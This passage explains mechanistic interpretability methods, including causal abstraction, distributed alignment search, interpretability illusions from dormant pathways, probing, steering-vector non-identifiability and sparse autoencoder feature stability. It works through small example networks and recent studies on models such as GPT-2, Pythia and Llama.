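| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
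| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points. Each model depends most on a different type of head, and removing the heads Pythia depends on most makes the other two models more accurate. Xu describes these as three mechanistic implementations of the same task.

Alternatively, all three models might go through the same steps but have backups for different ones. Removing a group of heads does the most damage when their step has no backup, so the most damaging removal would affect a different step in each model even if the algorithm were the same. The accuracy score also misses some effects. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy, but it reduced the average margin between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95. These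 heads were therefore doing something relevant to the task in all three models. To find out whether the models use different algorithms, researchers would need to trace what each type of head passes to the next while holding possible backups at their original values.

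## Matching an algorithm to a network's internal states

In a circuit search, researchers start with a network's components and then work out what they compute. They can also start with an algorithm that would produce the network's behaviour and look for its steps inside the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". Starting with an algorithm makes mechanisms easier to compare, but it requires an exact definition of what counts as a network carrying out a step.

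### Causal abstraction

Most researchers who start from an algorithm rely on *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. The detailed model is the network, whose variables are activations. The simpler one is the algorithm, whose variables are things like "the first two shapes match". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define the relation with two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

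τ(Run(L with *i*)) = Run(H with ω(*i*))

Running the network or the algorithm gives the values of all its variables once the computation has finished. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or one can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. If both routes always lead to the same state, mathematicians say they *commute*. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also match on ordinary runs.

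The map τ usually sends many network states to one algorithm state, which makes multiple realisation precise. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the mathematical term *fibre* for the set of low-level values that map to a given high-level value. The fibre of "the shapes match" contains every pattern of activity that realises that judgement. All these patterns must have the same effect on the algorithm's later steps, as Woodward requires of the realisers of a high-level cause. If two of them led to different answers with everything else the same, an algorithm that gave them one value could not predict the network's output.

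### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists test children and chimpanzees on a task called hierarchical equality. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match within both pairs or differ within both pairs.

An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the shapes match, *B*₂ is 1 if the faces match, and the answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. Each step is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

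Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and an output *y*. Every neuron outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In these tables of weights, each row belongs to a sending unit and each column to a receiving one:

```
W₁ =  1  −1   0   0      W₂ =  1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
     −1   1   0   0            1  −1   1   0             1
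      0   0   1  −1           −1   1   0   1         −0.99
      0   0  −1   1           −1   1   0   1         −0.99
```

The first two neurons in the first hidden layer compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁. Both output 0 when the inputs are equal, and one outputs 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0. The map therefore sets *B*₁ to 1 if these two neurons have equal activations, and sets *B*₂ in the same way from the other two neurons. The answer *C* is 1 if *y* is 0. "The first pair differs" has two realisers, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1).

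Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), so the first pair matches and the second differs. The correct answer is 0. We then change the first two neurons and let the rest of the network run as usual.

| First two neurons | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | *y* | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as in the ordinary run | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
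| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting the neurons to (1, 0) or (0, 1) corresponds to setting *B*₁ to 0. Both pairs then count as different, so the algorithm's answer changes to 1, and so does the network's.

The algorithm doesn't match the network when the activations are (1, 1). The map translates these equal activations to "the first pair matches", but the next layer adds them together and responds as it would to a difference. However, no input produces (1, 1), and Geiger and colleagues limit the interventions in this kind of abstraction to activations that real inputs produce. With that limit, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

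### Searching for directions to swap

An *interchange intervention* gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. Researchers do this in the network by patching, and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. Setting the neurons to (1, 0) is an interchange intervention because an input whose first pair is 1 and 0 produces those values. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

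In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. Researchers found no such match in a network they trained on hierarchical equality, but after rotating the space of activations, they could match each variable to a set of directions.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns such a rotation:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of directions.
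2. Take a "base" input and a "source" input, and calculate what the algorithm would output on the base input if the variable had its value from the source input.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activations, replace the base's values along the chosen directions with the source's, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

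For one direction **v** of length 1, the new activation is

**h**(base) + [**v**·**h**(source) − **v**·**h**(base)] **v**

where the dot is the measurement along a direction. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many directions to swap. Neither version searches the whole network at once, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right location can mean repeating the procedure at many sites.

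DAS trains the rotation to produce the outputs that the hypothesised algorithm predicts, so it looks for directions that are *sufficient* to control the output. High interchange intervention accuracy therefore needs further support before it shows which directions were responsible in the ordinary run. The usual interpretation, given in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), is that high accuracy means the network faithfully implements the algorithm.

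### Two algorithms with 159 mappings

Méloux and colleagues tested the algorithm-first strategy on the same small XOR network in which they had found 85 perfect circuits. Many formulas compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 that could fit in a network of that depth and tested only two. For each of these two, they searched through groups of neurons and ways of reading their activations as true or false.

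The search found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, after excluding those that were narrower versions of others. Both algorithms had perfect mappings. The search used ordinary neurons without rotation, so the flexibility of DAS does not explain these results.

The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

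Several mappings of a single algorithm need not conflict, because a network can carry the same content in more than one place. Perfect mappings of different algorithms are harder to reconcile. Of the two formulas, only "A or B, but not both" includes a step that checks whether both inputs are on. The accuracy scores cannot show whether the network detected "both on" before it answered.

### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

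A rotation is a restricted kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may relabel a layer's activations in any reversible way. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
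- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first covers activations that occur without any intervention in that layer. Since each of these activations belongs to a different input, the map can assign it a number and repeat that number in every coordinate. With two coordinates, the activation for input 1 becomes (1, 1) and the activation for input 2 becomes (2, 2). Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value the algorithm's variable should have.

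The second stage covers interventions. Swapping the first coordinate of input 2 into input 1 gives (2, 1), a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map has to translate (2, 1) back into some activation, but the definition doesn't specify which one. The map's designer can therefore look up what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose an activation that makes the network output the same thing. A suitable activation is always available because there are uncountably many to choose from and only countably many combinations to cover.

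The match is perfect because the designer has written the algorithm into the map. The rest of the network only has to produce each answer when given a suitable activation.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to neural networks with several layers. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the task with Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated.

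With an eight-layer map, they reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random, and which therefore could not have learned any algorithm for the task. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

In the 410-million-parameter model, performance on the task began to improve only after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point. A linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's performance.

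With the flexible maps, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence about where a network computes things also disappeared. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while a flexible map matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. The one exception was an algorithm that begins by copying the first input. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the trained maps were still too simple.

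### Rocks and computation

Philosophers have worried about this kind of result for decades. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his theorem alongside a similar claim by John Searle about programs and complex objects.

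A rock can illustrate Putnam's argument because its atoms are in a slightly different arrangement each second. A program might go from state A to state B and back to A. If we define A as "the arrangement at noon or the arrangement two seconds later" and B as the arrangement one second after noon, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The argument gives one physical basis many computations, which is the reverse of multiple realisability. It also uses the kind of definition that Fodor distrusted, in which "or" joins states that have nothing else in common.

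*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains the standard reply, which is that a mapping must fit both the states the system actually went through and those it would have gone through if it had started differently. David Chalmers added in 1996 that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the physical system. The labels for the rock cover only what happened, so they fail the first requirement.

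Causal abstraction includes both requirements, because it tests interventions on separate variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem does not imply that a rock implements any algorithm, since a network still has to be large enough and give the right answers. But it does make a perfect match much weaker evidence than it seemed of how the network gets those answers.

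Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that computes the answer to hierarchical equality directly from all four inputs. A side unit records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. One can still find the original algorithm in this circuit by reading *B*₁ from the side unit and treating *B*₂ as 1 whenever the side unit's value equals the answer. But to set *B*₁ to 0, the experimenter has to change the side unit and also replace the rule that computes the answer with one that depends only on the second pair. The answer then depends on *B*₁ only because the experimenter changed the rule.

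### Restricting the map or testing new cases

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. One reason for this choice is that each layer takes weighted sums of earlier activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. The Pythia results also support the choice, because the linear map's score tracked what the model could do.

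But some small recurrent networks store information non-linearly, using an activation's direction to store a symbol and its size to store the symbol's position in a sequence. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model in which anyone had found a causal variable represented non-linearly. If researchers exclude non-linear maps, they cannot find such a variable, but if they allow every map, a successful match is meaningless. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They share the intuition that the linear map is more informative here, but say they cannot justify it formally.

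Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports maps that link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, the learned map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with linear maps more general than rotations, but some tasks could not be matched with rotations alone.

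Another reply is to require that a match hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences whose names had not appeared in training. An arbitrary map built to fit one set of inputs has no reason to work on others. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to explanation. For example, if a child succeeds with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, the child should also succeed with arrows. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

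Testing on new cases is a good way to guard against memorised maps, and Wu and colleagues, who developed DAS, also recommend it. But it doesn't show that a direction is responsible for the network's behaviour, because a direction can control the output on every possible input without being the one the network ordinarily uses.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

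*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The unit *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The unit *h*₁ also varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its weight to the output is zero. The unit *h*₂ has a strong connection to the output but is *dormant*, because it is always 0.

The direction **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. We can patch along it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The measurements along **v** are 5/√2 and 1/√2, and multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by **v** gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the original activation, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1).

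| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run, *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch *h*₃ from the second run into the first | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along **v** instead | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches make the network respond as if its input were 5, and would work for any pair of inputs. But the patch along **v** leaves *h*₃ at 1 and instead uses the variation in *h*₁ to turn on *h*₂, which changes the output. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone would not change the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along **v**.

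Language models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues studied the ninth MLP layer (layer 8, counting from 0) in the task with Mary and John. It lies between the heads that signal which name is repeated and the name movers that use this signal, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this layer that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name.

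| What they patched | Average fall in the right name's margin | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly raised the right name's margin, but patching one direction within it nearly halved the margin. The disconnected part of that direction had no effect alone, but taking it out removed most of the patch's effect. This is what one would expect if variation in the disconnected part activated a dormant part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in a similar test, so DAS can also find directions that the model uses.

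Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain why other researchers could change a fact a model recalls by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see such cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information, and dispute the evidence that the cases matter in practice.

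Wu and colleagues also object on practical grounds. Intervening on the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right. They had seen interchange intervention accuracies of about 85% in other work, so they would have treated 4% as a failure to find anything. They also note that the margin can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with this much influence could together change the answer. That is a fair reason to take the 46.7% fall in the margin seriously. But a researcher who insisted on high accuracy would not have accepted this direction, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also concluded that the layer holds hardly any information about the names'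 positions.

Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment more strongly. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained to change one specific answer into another matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and may not work for any other fact.

The deeper disagreement is about the small network. Its output is also equal to *x* − *x* + *x*, where the first term comes from the direction **v**, the second from the perpendicular direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), and the third from *h*₃. Patching along **v** changes 1 − 1 + 1 to 5 − 1 + 1, which is 5. On this description, **v** carries a copy of the input on every run and the second term cancels it, so **v** is not dormant. Whether **v** helps to produce the ordinary output then depends on the choice of variables, as the causal verdict did in Halpern's forest fire example.

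Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network but argue that it is not in GPT-2, where a similar change of description would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream. Their analysis suggests that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these layers carry pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. Their argument seems right for someone who wants to know which components produced the behaviour, though it rests on plausibility.

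Wu and colleagues also calculate that the test of removing the disconnected part would wrongly reject *h*₃, because patching along what remains of its direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But their vector is shorter than 1, and patching along a direction requires a unit vector. With a unit vector the result is 5, so *h*₃ passes. The direction **v** passes too, because the single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The test therefore doesn't help in so small a network, but this doesn't count against using it in GPT-2.

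Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states its goal. DAS can be enough to predict and control a model even if the directions it finds misdescribe the mechanism. The worry about dormant pathways remains for an investigator who wants to know what produced a particular output.

### Activations outside their normal range

In ordinary runs of the small network, *h*₂ is always 0 and *h*₁ always equals *h*₃. The activation (3, 2, 1) breaks both rules. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such departures from natural activations are common. It compared those activations with ones produced by DAS, by sparse autoencoders and by patching along the average difference between two groups of inputs. All three methods moved activations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other, even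 when the model's behaviour matched the researchers' predictions.

A departure from natural activations can be harmless, as when setting *h*₁ to 100 would be highly unnatural but would not affect the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore separates harmful departures from harmless ones. It notes that an earlier remedy, an additional training penalty on unnatural activations, makes them less common overall but doesn't target the harmful ones. It instead constructs cases in which the researchers know which interventions work through the wrong mechanism, and uses these cases to score detection methods. Other researchers have trained a model of natural activations and used it to move altered activations back towards the normal range.

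Judging patches by their distance from the normal range would give the wrong result in the small network, because the misleading patch, along **v**, is closer to that range than the patch to *h*₃. Patching *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because *h*₁ and *h*₃ differ. The nearest natural activation is (3, 0, 3), √8 (about 2.8) away. Patching along **v** gives (3, 2, 1), whose nearest natural activation is (2, 0, 2), √6 (about 2.4) away.

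Checking the values that change the output is more informative. When we patch *h*₃, the output changes because *h*₃ is 5, its value in the ordinary run on 5. When we patch along **v**, the output changes because *h*₂ is 2, a value it has in neither run.

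## Directions that can be read, steered or used

Researchers who single out a direction in a network's activations may be claiming that they can *read* a property of the input from it, that they can *steer* the network by adding it to the activations, or that the network *uses* it when nobody intervenes. Only a direction that the network uses can be responsible for its ordinary behaviour.

A layer of three numbers is enough to show how the claims differ. Suppose that the formality of a model's reply equals the first number plus the third, and that later layers do not use the second.

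| | Value on formal prompts | Value on casual prompts | Can we read formality from it? | Can we steer with it? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second number | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Third number | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No |

The third number is dormant, like the unit that the misleading patch activated in Makelov and colleagues' network. Raising it to 1 on a casual prompt makes the reply formal, but the number stays at 0 whenever the model replies formally without intervention.

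### What a probe can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. A linear probe calculates

**w**·**h** + *b*

where **h** is the activation, **w** is a direction and *b* is a constant. It predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. In the example, **w** = (1, 0, 0) with *b* = −0.5 gives 0.5 on formal prompts and −0.5 on casual ones, so it is always right. But **w** = (0, 1, 0) is always right too, although later layers ignore the number it reads.

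According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in models' activations, from syntax to sentence length. Two papers then questioned what these findings meant. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its predictions. It found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task.

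Amnesic probing tests a property rather than a particular direction. To remove formality from the three-number layer, we would have to erase it from both the first and second numbers. Replies would then stop varying in formality, which would show that the model depends on the layer's information about formality, but not that it gets that information only from the first number.

In brains, too, information that can be decoded isn't always used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

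Even when a network uses a concept, the best place to read it may not be the best place to disrupt it. The blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) covers 442 combinations of a model and a concept, such as negation or sentiment. In 304 of them (69%), removing the concept at the layer where it was clearest disrupted it less than removing it slightly later, once its direction had stopped changing. For Google's Gemma models, the later layer was the better target in only 44% of cases. For negation in GPT-2-XL, 59% of the separation between the concept and its opposite remained after the earlier removal, and 31% after the later one. These percentages measure how distinct the concept remained, not how the model's answers changed.

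Another example is "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained this way and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An investigator might therefore find information in such a model that its ordinary answers no longer depend on.

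### Why different vectors can steer alike

Researchers usually make a steering vector by collecting activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. In the three-number layer, the average is (1, 1, 0) on formal prompts and (0, 0, 0) on casual ones, so the steering vector is (1, 1, 0). The vector works, but its second number has no effect.

Let **g** list how much the reply's formality changes when each number rises by 1. Here **g** = (1, 0, 1). Adding a vector **v** with strength α changes formality by α(**g**·**v**), so two vectors **v** and **v**′ have the same effect whenever

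**g**·(**v** − **v**′) = 0

The two vectors can differ in any way that later layers ignore, or in several ways that cancel out.

| Vector added | Change in formality | How formal prompts ordinarily compare with casual ones along it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | +1 | Higher |
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | Higher |
| (0, 0, 1) | +1 | No different |
| (−1, 0, 2) | +1 | Lower |

The last vector points partly away from the first but raises formality just as much, because its third entry more than makes up for its negative first entry. A researcher who compared ordinary runs would see that neither of the last two vectors can explain why formal prompts receive formal replies, but could not distinguish the first two vectors. To discover that the second number does not affect the replies, the researcher would also have to change it alone.

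Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger version of this argument that covers a model's whole output. They replace **g** with a table *J* (the Jacobian), which has a row for every word the model could produce next and gives the effect of each number in the layer on that word's logit. If *J***v**₀ = 0, then later layers ignore **v**₀, and

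*J*(**v** + **v**₀) = *J***v** + *J***v**₀ = *J***v**

Any multiple of **v**₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as **v**. The paper concludes that steering vectors are not identifiable from a model's behaviour.

The equation is an approximation that works best for small changes. *J* also differs between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another. And a model has many more possible next words than numbers in a layer, so there may be no vector that leaves every word's logit unchanged. The argument is much stronger for a single trait, such as formality. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, the vectors that leave the trait's score unchanged on a given prompt fill 4,095 dimensions. Many different vectors can therefore make a reply equally formal, even if they change its wording in other ways.

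### Several directions for one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they made a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts and used other models to score the replies. They compared the scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

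In one experiment, adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector hardly changed the scores, with an average *d* of about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This is weak evidence that several directions work, because each combined vector still contained the original one, like the lamp together with a paperweight in the earlier example.

The additions also affected later layers. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a total distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the shifts from adding perpendicular vectors were smaller than the gap between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one. This alone predicts a ratio of shift to gap of 1/√2,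 or 0.71, and the ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios in Llama were lower, as expected given that its steering vectors affected the logits more than random ones did.

The pair also tried to estimate how much of each layer is inert by counting the dimensions in which activations vary. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama, but they used only 200 prompts. Because 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, almost any large layer would look mostly inert by this measure. A dimension in which activations don't vary is also not necessarily inert. In the three-number layer, the third number never varies, but changing it changes the reply.

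Their comparison of two ways to make a steering vector is better evidence. One vector was the average difference between the contrasting prompts, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they were never close to parallel. Yet the trait scores they produced differed by a *d* of at most about 0.25. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a similarity of −0.54, and their trait scores differed by a *d* of 0.19.

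How much this proves depends on how strongly each vector steers. If neither vector changed a trait much, their scores would be similar even if the vectors were very different. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering reliably shifts behaviour, but their tables of trait scores compare steered replies only with other steered replies. In a further test with new kinds of prompt, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the *familiar* prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy scores for those traits. Noise alone is not a convincing explanation, because *d* is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so more spread should make it smaller.

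Other evidence supports this. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap steered models by adding the vectors that individual neurons write to the residual stream. These vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods, even though the neurons were chosen without any training. The same neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so neurons that were good for steering were not always the best for detection. Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may be another behaviour with several directions.

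These experiments measure the effect of adding a vector, so they don't establish which of the tested directions, if any, carried formality or sentiment to the output before the intervention.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

Instead of looking for one direction at a time, researchers can try to break the whole activation into features. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

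**z** = σ(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d

The first step turns the activation **h** into a long list **z** of feature strengths. The function σ sets most of them to zero and allows none to be negative. The second step adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to give an approximation **ĥ**. Training reduces the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. Some versions also penalise using too many features, while the "TopK" version keeps only the *k* strongest.

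An autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations accurately, whatever later layers do with them. In the three-number layer, it would need a feature for the second number, because that number varies, but not for the third. Its features are therefore candidates for what someone can *read*, and showing that the network uses one takes a further experiment.

An activation can also have more than one good description. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), rounded to two places. The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction in the first dictionary. In the second, it is the sum of both directions, each multiplied by 1.41. For the same activation, a researcher using the first dictionary would report one active feature and a researcher using the second would report two.

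Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features also vary with the size of the dictionary and that features from different dictionaries can be merged, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Leask and colleagues concluded that the features are not "canonical" units, meaning units that any good analysis would arrive at. In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points ("seeds") and obtained substantially different features.

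### Ninety-six trainings of the same autoencoder

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The training data and their order were identical, so only the starting weights differed. They compared one autoencoder's features with those in each of the other 95, counting two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

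The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The threshold for a match is fairly loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46°, but unrelated directions in so large a space would be nearly perpendicular. After longer training, on 10 billion tokens of text, about 8% of features were still unstable.

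Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

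These tests measured average effects over a large sample of text. A feature with little effect on average could still matter on one input, so someone investigating an incident may not be able to ignore the unstable features.

Stability also depended on the autoencoder's design. An older version, which uses a penalty to limit the number of active features, had almost no unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. An investigator could therefore get more repeatable features by leaving more of the activation unexplained.

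Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were just noise. A *subspace* is the set of all points that one can reach by combining some directions, as a flat floor contains every combination of north and east. The unstable features from different training runs spanned much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a network could have definite features that autoencoders find only as a group, or it could have no preferred axes within the subspace. The Clock network, for example, arranges numbers in a circle, and any two perpendicular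 axes in the circle's plane will describe it.

A reproducible subspace is a safer answer than an irreproducible feature to the question of what is responsible for a behaviour, but a less precise one. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the whole layer's, so saying that the responsible activity lay somewhere among them would exclude little. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

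Repeatability still helps to filter out spurious features. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found areas that predicted the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem with neural networks, because probes and sparse autoencoders can both yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, the automatic descriptions of features could still score well, but few features were stable. A feature that keeps reappearing is therefore more likely to reflect something the network learned, though later layers may still ignore it.

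### The case for neurons

Neurons have an obvious advantage over learned features, which is that everyone who opens the same model finds the same ones. They are also less arbitrary than the axes of the residual stream. If an engineer multiplied a layer's activations by an invertible matrix *A* and replaced the next layer's weights *W* with *WA*⁻¹, the next layer would receive the same input as before, because

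(*WA*⁻¹)(*A***h**) = *W***h**

The individual numbers in **h** would change completely, but the network would behave in the same way.

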